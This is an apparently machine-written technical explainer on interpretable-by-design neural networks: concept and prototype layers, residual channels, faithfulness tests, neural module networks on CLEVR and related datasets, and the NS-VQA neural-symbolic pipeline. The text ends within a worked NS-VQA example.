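# Neural networks built from parts that can be inspected: modular, neural-symbolic and case-based designs

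## What makes a network inspectable, and how to test the claim

An interpretable-by-design neural network has parts that a person can read and that the network uses to compute its output. A part might count the objects in a picture, hold a score for "wing colour", or compare a new photograph with a stored one. Most neural networks have no such parts. Engineers train them only to predict well, and anyone who wants to know how a prediction came about has to work it out afterwards from the finished model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several names for the built-in approach, including "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc" and "inherently interpretable". The approach succeeds only if the parts do what their labels say, which labelling them does not guarantee.

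### From an input to a score

A deep network works on lists of numbers. It receives a photograph as the brightness of its pixels. For a sentence, it receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple fixed function to the results, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights in those sums.

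After many layers the input has become a hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that represents the input, or one position in it, inside the network. A last layer turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. If h is the hidden state and W_y is the list of weights that belongs to answer y, the logit is usually

ℓ_y = h₁W_y,₁ + h₂W_y,₂ + … + h_dW_y,d

and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

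Nothing here gives h₁ or h₂ a meaning. Training compares the final probabilities with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, so only the output is scored. If the hidden state comes out of a linear step, an engineer can change its numbers by multiplying it by any invertible matrix, then multiply the last layer by the inverse of that matrix and get exactly the same logits. Good predictions therefore don't show what any particular number in the hidden state stands for. The number may still track something a person would recognise, but ordinary training did not require it to.

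Models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same input, according to earlier work cited in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model that was not trained to support it. Each tool for doing this has a characteristic weakness. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from the hidden state, such as whether a noun is plural. Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Occlusion means blanking out part of the input and watching the output. But a photograph with a grey square in the middle may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because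 the input is strange rather than because of what the square hides. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Madsen and colleagues cite a finding that different random starting points produce different dictionaries for the same model.

An explanation can also go wrong by describing a stand-in. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, discuss COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to it, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not account for. Rudin and colleagues consider this faulty logic, since a variable can matter in the copy and not in the original. (They do not clear COMPAS either;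 its dependence on race remains unknown.)

A network can be made easier to inspect by constraining it from the start. The builder minimises prediction error plus a penalty for being hard to read, or searches only among models of a readable form. Sensible constraints depend on the field. A short decision tree suits a table of medical records, but it would not make sense to limit an image classifier to four pixels.

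*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A probe fails this test because removing it doesn't change the output.

The case for building explanations into a network can hold even if some post-hoc methods work. Researchers can also intervene inside a finished network, changing one component and recording what happens. Gao and colleagues grant that this gives more faithful results, though usually about details too fine to add up to an account of the whole network. Built-in explanations have limits too. Ji and colleagues warn that giving a network a separate structure for "contributions" does not make the contributions meaningful. Without further constraints, the numbers in that structure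 can still encode spurious correlations.

### Four ways to give a part a meaning

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) splits most designs into three parts: a backbone that turns the raw input into a hidden state, a map from the hidden state to readable quantities, and a final map from those quantities to the answer. The backbone is an ordinary network. Designs differ mostly in how the readable quantities get their meaning.

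A part can get its meaning from a task. A module has defined inputs and outputs and its own job, such as finding all the dogs in an image, and a controller decides which modules handle which input.

A part can also have a name. A concept is a property, such as "wing colour", that the designer ties to one variable in the model, typically by labelling the training examples for that property and penalising the network when the variable differs from the label. Barbiero notes that the layer computing such concepts can use exactly the same formula as a sparse autoencoder's. The two differ only in training, so reading the layer's code would not reveal which one was trained with human labels.

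Examples can show what part of a network represents, in place of a name. A prototype is a stored vector that the model compares with new inputs, and it is tied to one or more training examples. Barbiero uses the concept "round", with an apple and a ball as positive examples and a fridge and a book as negative ones. If a new object is closer to the fridge and the book, its score for "round" should be near zero. A person can inspect the examples but has to judge in what way the new object resembles them.

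Lastly, a designer can remove most of the connections. If a number inside the network depends on only a handful of others, a person has some hope of tracing those connections and working out what the number does. Nobody assigns its meaning in advance, so the design only shortens the search for it. Gao and colleagues caution that strong sparsity can make training harder and limit what the network can compute.

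*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability relative to a user. It compares two ways of reaching an answer about an input. In the first, the model computes the answer, which is then translated into human terms. In the second, the input's features are translated into human terms, and the user draws the conclusion. The model is fully interpretable to that user if both ways give the same answer for every input, and partly interpretable if they do so only for some.

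Checking this directly is feasible only for tiny inputs, since even a hundred black-or-white pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰. If the answer depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to check, which is a practical argument for a layer of concepts. This advantage disappears if the answer also depends on anything else. Fewer concepts are also easier for a reader to follow. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes the reader's limits a separate requirement, because a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined and still be too long for anyone to follow.

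### A last layer that adds up

In most of these designs, by Barbiero's account, the final map is a simple linear model: multiply each readable part by a weight and add. Suppose a network for recognising birds ends in three named parts, with these (invented) values for the answer "cardinal":

| Part | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Pointed crest | 0.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
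| Webbed feet | 0.2 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| **Logit** | | | **2.5** |

Setting the crest to zero lowers the logit by exactly 1.5, to 1.0. Setting the webbed feet to zero raises it by 0.8, to 3.3. A reader can work out both changes without running the experiment, because the explanation is the same sum that produces the logit.

The exactness holds for logits but not for probabilities. If the network converts this one logit into a yes-or-no probability with the usual logistic function, 2.5 becomes 92.4%. Without the crest the probability is 73.1%, without the red plumage 66.8%, and without either 31.0%. Removing each feature separately lowers the probability by 19.3 and 25.6 points, which sum to 44.9, but removing both at once lowers it by 61.4.

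Many designs add one more term, a residual channel, which carries information to the output without passing through the readable parts. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, write the logits of their language model PRISM as

ℓ = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

where W is the last layer, the pᵢ are prototypes, the aᵢ are their activations, and r is whatever the prototypes fail to reproduce of the hidden state. Anyone who removes a prototype to see its effect has to hold r constant, as Ley and colleagues do. Since r is by definition the remainder, recomputing it would put the missing piece straight back and the logit would not move at all.

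The same algebra shows that exactness is easy to achieve. If a hidden state is split into three random vectors and a remainder, the contributions still add up to the logit. If the bird network has a residual term of 7.5, the logit is 10 and removing the crest still lowers it by exactly 1.5, but the three named parts account for a quarter of the score.

### Questions to put to a design

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an inherently interpretable model: nativeness, agreement, validity, interpretation and coverage. The conditions are rather well suited to Guide Labs' language models, which have an additive layer of concepts, but they also work as a checklist for other designs.

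One test of an inspectable part is whether the network really uses it. To count as native, a part must belong to the computation that produces the output, which is the criterion Gao and colleagues use. This is only a minimum requirement, because a part with a weight close to zero belongs to that computation but hardly affects the output.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the named part. Agreement compares the change in the logit predicted from the explanation alone with the change measured after the intervention, and the two must not differ by more than a stated tolerance. For an additive last layer, the tolerance can be zero if the intervention happens in that layer and everything else stays fixed. This doesn't hold for editing the crest out of the photograph, because that changes the hidden state and therefore all three scores.

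Validity is the further requirement that the intervention be of a kind the model encountered in training. A language model trained to fill in masked words has learned how to respond to a blank. One trained only to predict the next word has not, so we may learn little about the removed word from its reaction to a blank.

Faithfulness has no single test, and the choice of test can decide the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that each of three published criteria can disagree with another about which of two explanations is more faithful. Two of the criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Sufficiency keeps only those words and gives a better rating when the model's score drops little, while comprehensiveness deletes them and gives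 a better rating when the score drops a lot.

Suppose a classifier scores how positive a film review is. Praise with the word "truly" scores 0.9, praise without it scores 0.7, and a review with no praise scores 0.5. A review containing "truly", "superb" and "wonderful" therefore scores 0.9, and two common tests disagree about whether "superb" or "truly" better explains that score. Sufficiency measures how little the score falls when only the chosen word is kept. "Superb" does better on this test, because the score falls by 0.2 with "superb" alone and by 0.4 with "truly" alone. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the chosen word is deleted. Here "truly" does better, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.2, while deleting "superb" changes nothing as long as "wonderful" remains. Neither test is faulty, but they make different changes to the input. Shanklin and colleagues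 argue that the phrase "accurately reflects the model" leaves such choices open, and that they have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. For the designs here, any claim that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to state the intervention and the measurement behind it.

An explanation can perfectly predict the effect of changing a variable while the variable's label still misleads people about what it represents. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. This problem is called concept leakage, and detecting it takes other evidence, such as people judging the label against examples or tests of what else the variable encodes. The 2026 paper by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues proposes checking whether a variable changes in the direction its label implies. For example, the model's score for "size" should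 go up when an apple is enlarged. A variable that fails this check has the wrong label, but passing does not rule out leakage.

Coverage requires the readable parts to account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the rest to be reported. Madsen and colleagues measure this fraction as a share of the logit's total magnitude. They count unlabelled concepts as readable, so the share can overstate how much of the prediction a person can read.

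Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use a coarser measure. They run a model normally, run it again with the residual channel cut off from the input, and count how often the two predictions agree. The measures can give different results, because a residual that contributes 5% of the logit can decide between two answers that get almost the same score from the concepts.

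Debot and Marra found that models with a residual channel relied on it heavily when trained only for accuracy, both on photographs of celebrities and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Some did so even when the concepts contained everything the task needed and the final map was flexible enough to use them. When the final map is a plain weighted sum, the model has to pass some combinations of concepts through the residual, because no weighted sum of two yes-or-no concepts can express "one or the other but not both".

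A training penalty on disagreement between the two runs helped a good deal. When the task was to judge whether a celebrity looks young, the most accurate model with a linear last layer scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. That is only one task, but it suggests that some of the bypassing was not needed for accuracy.

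Measuring how much accuracy a network loses by using readable parts requires a matched baseline, an ordinary network with the same backbone, data and training budget. Without one, the effect of the readable parts can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the two models. Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of backbone with and without their concept module, on the same data and with the same training schedule.

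Even then the match was not perfect. Their library of concepts has a fixed size, so the module makes up about 89% of parameters at the 10-million scale and about 4% in Steerling-8B, their largest model. They also set slightly higher computing budgets for the versions with concepts, because the smallest models gave unreliable estimates. Researchers disagree about whether readability has to reduce accuracy, and Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general trade-off.

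### What a readable last stage leaves unread

A design can do well on all of these questions and still have an opaque backbone. The bird network's last layer shows that the crest scored 0.5 and added 1.5 to the logit, but not how the backbone computed the 0.5. The score may depend on the feathers on the bird's head, or it may depend on the bare branches behind the bird if most crested birds in the training photographs sat on bare branches.

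Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers particular questions about the output and does not make the entire model understandable. Ley and colleagues leave PRISM's backbone unchanged. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculations a person can follow from models that a person can follow only in part. By this distinction, a model with a readable last stage on an ordinary backbone is only partly interpretable.

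Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a model can predict accurately, and an explanation can describe that model faithfully, without the model working the way the world does. They are writing about post-hoc methods in science, but the point also applies to built-in explanations. A faithful account of why a network answered "cardinal" is evidence about the network, and an ornithologist would need more evidence to draw conclusions about cardinals.

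## Neural module networks: assembling a network for each question

A neural module network answers each question about a picture by assembling a new network from small trained modules, each with a named task. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). They began by observing that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares the task of finding the dog with "What colour is the dog?" and the task of naming a place with "Where is the cat?" A network that has learned these parts should be able to answer questions that combine them in ways not seen in training.

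### One question from start to finish

Take "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one of their own examples. An off-the-shelf grammatical parser works out which words depend on which, and hand-written rules turn the result into a layout, the plan of which modules to use and how to connect them:

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

A small backbone first turns the picture into a grid of features, with one list of numbers for each region. The modules then run from the innermost outward, mostly exchanging attention maps. An attention map is a grid with a single number for each region, which should be high where the thing in question is.

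| Module | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | Image features | A map that should be high on red shapes |
| attend[circle] | Image features | A map that should be high on circles |
| re-attend[above] | The circle map | A map that should be high just above the circles |
| combine[and] | The red map and the shifted map | A map that should be high only where both are |
| measure[is] | The combined map | Probabilities for "yes" and "no" |

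A person can lay any of these maps over the picture. If the network wrongly answers "no", the maps may show that attend[circle] missed the circle, or that re-attend[above] moved the attention to the wrong place. Later papers call these operations find and relocate. They also add filter, which narrows a map to regions with another property; count, which turns a map into a number; and describe, which names a property of the marked region.

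The table uses "should" because nothing in the design guarantees these behaviours. All the modules are trained together, and only to get the final answer right. Andreas and colleagues call the names a "notational convenience", since no rule makes the module labelled "cat" detect cats and not couches. They expected reuse to keep each module to its named job. The same attend[red] is used in every question that mentions red, so if it did some other job, many answers would be wrong. On simple pictures of coloured shapes, the maps they inspected did look right.

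The module network was also accurate on those pictures, which form a test set called SHAPES with 244 yes-or-no questions and 15,616 images. It answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for an ordinary network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers removed every question that needed six modules from the training data, the network still answered 89.7% of such questions correctly.

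Questions about photographs were harder. On VQA, a large set of such questions written by people, the modules alone scored 42.7%, while a model that reads only the question scored 48.8%. The full system reached 54.8%, about a point above the best earlier model, because it averaged the modules' answer with the answer of a second network that reads the whole question. The second network restores details that the parser drops, such as whether the answer should be "kite" or "kites", and makes sensible guesses, such as that a bear is brown. It is also a residual channel, and its contribution does not appear in the attention maps.

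### CLEVR, a test with known steps

Questions about photographs are a poor test of reasoning, because many need only one step and a model can often guess the answer from the wording. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset designed to remove both problems. It has 100,000 computer-rendered images and nearly a million generated questions. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Answering one of the questions requires finding the big sphere, then a brown metal object to its left, then the cylinder to the left of that, and giving the cylinder's size.

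Each question comes with a symbolic program. "How many red things are there?" corresponds to count(filter_color(red, scene())), and running the program on the stored description of the scene gives the correct answer. The generator also balances the answers within each family of questions, so a model given only the question gets about 12.5% on colours, which is chance with eight colours. The stored descriptions matter most for research on modules because they let researchers check the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

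Johnson and colleagues warned against treating CLEVR accuracy as a goal in itself, since a system hand-designed around the CLEVR world might do well there and fail everywhere else. The dataset did immediately expose a weakness in the 2015 design, whose parsing rules could not handle the longer questions.

### Learning the layout

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, replaced the parser with a trained one. In their End-to-End Module Networks, a recurrent network reads the question and writes out a list of modules. For each module it also computes weights over the words of the question, and the weighted average of the word vectors, x_txt, tells the module what to work on. The find module, for example, computes

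a = conv₂(conv₁(x_vis) ⊙ W x_txt)

where x_vis is the grid of image features, conv₁ and conv₂ are small learned filters, and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. One find module can now look for anything that the words describe, where the 2015 design needed separate weights for "red" and "circle". The count module never sees the picture. It takes the numbers in the attention map, together with their maximum and minimum, and computes a weighted sum for each possible answer.

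The choice of module is discrete, so ordinary training can't adjust it in small steps. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which they sampled layouts, measured how well the assembled networks answered, and made good layouts more likely. Trained from scratch, this method reached 69.0% accuracy on CLEVR, barely better than the 68.5% of a non-modular attention network. Imitating layouts derived from CLEVR's own programs raised accuracy to 78.9%, and further search afterward raised it to 83.7%.

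One of their examples shows an early problem with relying on module labels. The find module should have marked a red metallic thing, and a later module should then have moved the attention to its right. But find also gave weight to the word "right", which let it concentrate on the left half of the image, where an object with something to its right is likely to be. Hu and colleagues present this as a strength of learned attention, but a person who relied on the label would expect find to mark red metallic things wherever they are.

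Their follow-up, *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018), replaced the all-or-nothing choice with a weighted average. At each step the network runs every module and averages the results, using weights that a controller computes from the question. The modules store their maps on a stack and retrieve the latest first, so a comparison can use two earlier results. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary gradient-based training works. Without any example layouts, the network reached 93.0% on CLEVR, compared with 69.0% for the 2017 model. The averaging mattered mostly during training, since by the end a single module usually received over 98% of the weight.

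### Forcing the modules to pass maps

Other researchers raised accuracy by giving up the maps. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) trained one network to write a program and another to execute it. Their modules share a generic design and pass each other large blocks of features that people cannot read. To see what such a module attends to, a researcher has to compute a post-hoc visualisation. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) show that these visualisations can be misleading. When they changed only a later step, from asking about colour to asking about size, the visualisation of the earlier step that locates a cylinder also changed.

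Their own Transparency by Design networks keep the 2017 program writer and redesign the modules. Every module that locates something must output a single attention map, and the next module must use it. The "and" and "or" modules have nothing to learn, because they take the smaller and the larger, respectively, of two numbers at each position. The networks also drop the common convention that attention sums to one over the image. Under that convention, a perfect "car" map gives a lone car a score of 1 but each of two cars only ½, so a car's score depends on how many cars are in the image.

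Mascharka and colleagues then compared the maps with CLEVR's stored object positions, checking whether the centre of each marked region fell on a correct object. Precision is the share of marked regions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the module marked. The first version had 98.7% accuracy but a precision of only 0.41. Its maps had faint marks all over the background, which later modules could ignore because the background contains no objects. Training for correct answers therefore did not push the network to remove the marks. A small penalty on attention raised precision to 0.90 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. A finer image grid then brought precision to 0.98, recall to 0.99 and accuracy to 99.1%.

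| Model | Modular | Example layouts in training | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | No | No | 68.5% |
| 2015 modules with layouts supplied | Yes | Yes | 72.1% |
| End-to-End Module Networks | Yes | Yes | 83.7% |
| People | – | – | 92.6% |
| Stack Neural Module Networks | Yes | No | 93.0% |
| Relation network | No | No | 95.5% |
| Stack Neural Module Networks | Yes | Yes | 96.5% |
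| Program writer with generic modules | Yes | Yes | 96.9% |
| FiLM | No | No | 97.6% |
| MAC | No | No | 98.9% |
| Transparency by Design | Yes | Yes | 99.1% |

MAC, the strongest non-modular alternative, repeats one general-purpose step, attending to some of the words and part of the image each time. It scores 98.9% on CLEVR and the Transparency by Design network scores 99.1%, which shows that passing readable maps need not lower accuracy much on this dataset. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the Transparency by Design network was trained on correct programs and MAC was not.

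The maps also helped find faults. In a variant of CLEVR, cubes and cylinders have different colours in training and swap colours in the test. Accuracy fell from 98.8% with the training colours to 75.4% with the swapped ones. The maps showed that the module for "brown" worked on any shape, but the module for "cube" missed a cyan cube and partly marked a brown cylinder, because the network had learned to rely partly on colour to recognise shapes. After further training on the swapped colours, accuracy was above 96% in both conditions.

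### Whether people can use the maps

The 2018 stack paper also tested how well people understand these networks. Hu and colleagues showed evaluators the intermediate steps of three models and asked them to rate the clarity of the reasoning from 1 to 4. In a second task, they hid the final answer and asked evaluators to predict whether the model would get the question right. The model was right in half of the cases, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

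| Model | Clarity (1–4) | Correct predictions of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack network, with example layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Stack network, without example layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

People clearly found the modular networks easier to follow, but it is doubtful that they understood them better. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and only the stack network trained without example layouts is clearly above chance. Its interval overlaps with MAC's, so its advantage over MAC may be luck. The network that people rated clearest has the lowest score for prediction. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained to imitate expert layouts produces steps that look intuitive but may not reflect how it solves the problem.

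### Do the modules do their jobs?

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested that suspicion. Earlier papers had mostly looked at a few examples, but Subramanian and colleagues had people write down what each module should output for 536 examples with images and 215 with text. They then compared the modules' actual outputs with these annotations. They supplied the correct program each time, so no error could come from the layout.

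They call the resulting property module-wise faithfulness. It measures whether someone who reads the program would correctly predict what each step produces. Unlike tests of faithfulness by intervention, it doesn't involve changing a module and observing the effect on the answer.

In the image task, NLVR2, the model must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program is equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))). An object detector proposes boxes, and each module gives every box a probability. A module selects a box if the probability exceeds one half. The box counts as correct if the area it shares with a box drawn by a person is more than half of the area the two cover together. The score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Because the detector misses some objects, perfect modules could score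 at most 0.89.

The most accurate module network scored 0.11. It judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.7% for LXMERT, the ordinary network it was built on, using the same data. The modular structure barely reduced accuracy, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about what the steps did. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and the count module still produced the right number, three.

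The explanation is that count, in that version, receives the image features of the boxes, weighted by their probabilities, and passes them through a small network of its own, which lets it do some of the recognising. Training rewards only the final answer, so once count can compensate for errors in find, training does little to correct them. An earlier module can also do a later one's work. If find[dogs] marks only the black dogs, for example, filter[black] has no other dogs to remove.

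Word vectors also leak information. LXMERT's vector for each word depends on the words around it, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may already encode "red", and a find module that receives only "car" can search for red cars. In one test sentence about llamas eating, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating and there were none.

Subramanian and colleagues tried four remedies. Sum-count adds the probabilities and has no adjustable numbers, so every error in find affects the total. Graph-count also ignores the image features, but it has a few hundred adjustable numbers that let it merge overlapping boxes. The third remedy blanks out all the other words before computing the vector for "car". The fourth trains find and filter beforehand on questions like "Are there any red cars?" with the correct boxes supplied.

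| Version | Accuracy | Module-wise faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | – |
| Count with image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words blanked | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, modules trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best combination is 2.5 points less accurate than the unfaithful network, and its score is still only about half of what the detector's boxes allow. Some of the shortfall comes from failing to recognise objects. The find module scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins. The scoring is also strict about near misses. Under a more lenient rule for partly overlapping boxes, the worst version rises from 0.11 to 0.25 and the best from 0.47 to 0.62. The exact figures therefore shouldn't be given much weight, but the best version outscored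 the worst under every scoring method that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

The text task, DROP, asks questions about paragraphs, and many of the questions involve numbers or dates. Here a module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The score adds up the negative natural logarithm of the probability on each phrase the module should have picked, so lower is better. A module that puts half its probability on the only correct phrase scores 0.69.

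On text, the network trained on answers and some programs scored 65.3 on answers and 11.2 on faithfulness, where lower is better. Adding rough automatic labels for two kinds of module, those that find numbers and dates, improved the faithfulness score to 6.5. Modules without labels of their own also improved, and the answer score rose slightly, to 65.7.

Removing the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the faithfulness score, where lower is better, to 8.4 (the baseline is evidently 6.5, not 11.2). Without a module that picks the longest touchdown, find[touchdown] has to pick it instead of returning all the touchdowns. Another experiment, on networks trained without programs, removed a module that could extract an answer directly and skip the reasoning. Faithfulness improved from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

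Modules that faithfully did their intended jobs helped networks handle new kinds of question about text, but not about images. After training on text questions involving "maximum" and "greater than", the network with labelled modules scored 78.3 on questions involving "minimum" and "less than", compared with 32.3 without the labels. On images, the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

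Later work looked for supervision that is easier to obtain. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) pairs questions that share a step and penalises the network if the shared step gives different results. This improved the overall faithfulness score on text from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better), and accuracy also rose. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) gives modules direct feedback on their intermediate outputs, but notes that correct outputs are not available for every module.

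### Why the list of modules was hard to extend

Someone has to decide which modules a network will have. CLEVR needs 25 functions, and GQA, a dataset of generated questions about real photographs, needs 48. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* that a standard module network needs more modules and more parameters as the number of functions grows, and that it has no module for a function missing from its training.

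Chen and colleagues instead use a single network that takes a "recipe" as an extra input. The recipe for filtering pink things reads "function: filter, type: color, attribute: pink". Recipes with K slots and N possible values per slot can specify up to Nᴷ functions without adding a module. To teach the network what the recipes mean, they run each program on the annotated scene and train the network to point at the object the program finds at each step.

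On GQA this reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for a standard module network and 58.0% for MCAN, a strong non-modular model. A system that first builds a full description of the scene reached 63.2%. The recipes also carried over to new functions. With no training examples for checking an object's shape, the network was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 74% with full training.

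The drawback is that the modules are less clearly separated. Chen and colleagues call the result "inherently a monolithic network" because all functions use the same weights. When they checked the steps, the network's first choice of object was correct 59% of the time, and functions that relate one object to another succeeded only 44% of the time.

### Modular successors

Most successors now have a language model write the layout as ordinary code. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) describes two early examples, VisProg and ViperGPT, in which a language model writes Python that calls pretrained vision models. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) places both in the same line of work as neural module networks and adds that the older designs often needed correct programs or other detailed annotation for training. Using code this way also eases the problem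 that Subramanian and colleagues found, because if the find module is a separately trained object detector, its function can't change while the system learns to answer questions.

*Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for questions like "Which soda has the least sugar?", and a separate engine filters and compares the items on a shelf. *VisualCoding* (2026) stores programs for reuse, each with a rule for when to trust its answer.

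*Solve Vision with Code* (2026) tested three agents that write programs to draw videos, using a benchmark of visual problems whose answers are videos. The agents scored 0.893 to 0.923, while the best model that generates video directly scored 0.670. But on tasks that depend on recognising a rule or recalling a fact, the agent more often worked out the answer itself and wrote it into the program. Such a program shows how the answer is drawn but not how the agent reached it, much as the 2020 programs did not show what the count module was doing.

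*Distilling Neuro-Symbolic Programs into 3D Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) goes back to a single trained model, which answers questions about three-dimensional scenes by writing out a plan, a list of objects, the execution and the answer. Users can replace the plan or the object list with a better one from another system, and the model continues from there without retraining. This makes it easy to intervene, but the fact that the model can continue from a new plan doesn't by itself show that its answer follows from that plan.

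Some newer designs keep neural modules but base them on a process defined outside the network. *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (2025) has one module for each stage of chip manufacturing and connects them in the order a product passes through the factory. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) sets up its modules without training, so that they carry out the steps of a known algorithm exactly. This makes each module's function certain, but the method only works for procedures that somebody can already write down.

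The question also arises for mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether experts specialize in subjects such as mathematics or Spanish. They used Command A+, which has 128 experts and uses eight per token. They picked six groups of 16 experts based on what the router sent them, then switched each group off. To pass, a group's removal had to damage performance on its own subject at least three times as much as on any other.

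Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test. Switching off the mathematics group also hurt general reasoning, though the samples were small. Salomone and colleagues add that verdicts for the other groups changed with the texts and measures used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports clearer separation at the level of individual neurons. Removing neurons important for one language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The separation was weaker for physical reasoning, where performance fell 3.9 times as much within the domain as outside it.

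*EMO* (2026) creates the separation during training by restricting all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. The resulting groups of experts correspond to subject areas, and the model performs as well as a standard mixture of experts. Nobody assigns the subjects beforehand, so a person still has to find out what each group does.

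## NS-VQA: a neural scene parser and a symbolic program

In the module networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested, the counting module could compensate for the finding module's mistakes, so the steps stopped matching their names. Ordinary computer code cannot do this. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) used neural networks only to read the picture and the question, and left the reasoning to code.

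NS-VQA starts with a scene parser, which turns the picture into a table with one row for each object. A question parser turns the question into a symbolic program. An executor written in Python then runs the program on the table, without access to the picture.

The scene parser has two networks. The first, a standard object detector called Mask R-CNN, outlines each object and labels its shape, size, colour and material. The second takes the outlined object and the full picture and estimates the object's position. The question parser is a recurrent network that reads the question and writes out one operation at a time. Each operation has fixed input and output types. For example, filter takes a list of objects and returns the ones that match, while count takes a list and returns a number.

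### One question on four objects

Suppose the question is "How many red things are left of the large cylinder?" and the scene parser has produced this (invented) table:

| Object | Shape | Size | Colour | Material | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cube | Small | Red | Metal | 1.0 |
| 2 | Cylinder | Large | Blue | Rubber | 3.5 |
| 3 | Sphere | Small | Red | Rubber | 2.2 |
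| 4 | Cube | Large | Red | Metal | 5.1 |

The middle column below shows what each step of the program returns. The last column shows what happens if the scene parser wrongly records object 3 as brown.

| Step | Correct table | Object 3 recorded as brown |
|---|---|---|
| scene | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| filter_size[large] | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| filter_shape[cylinder] | 2 | 2 |
| unique | 2 | 2 |
| relate_left | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
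| filter_color[red] | 1, 3 | 1 |
| count | **2** | **1** |

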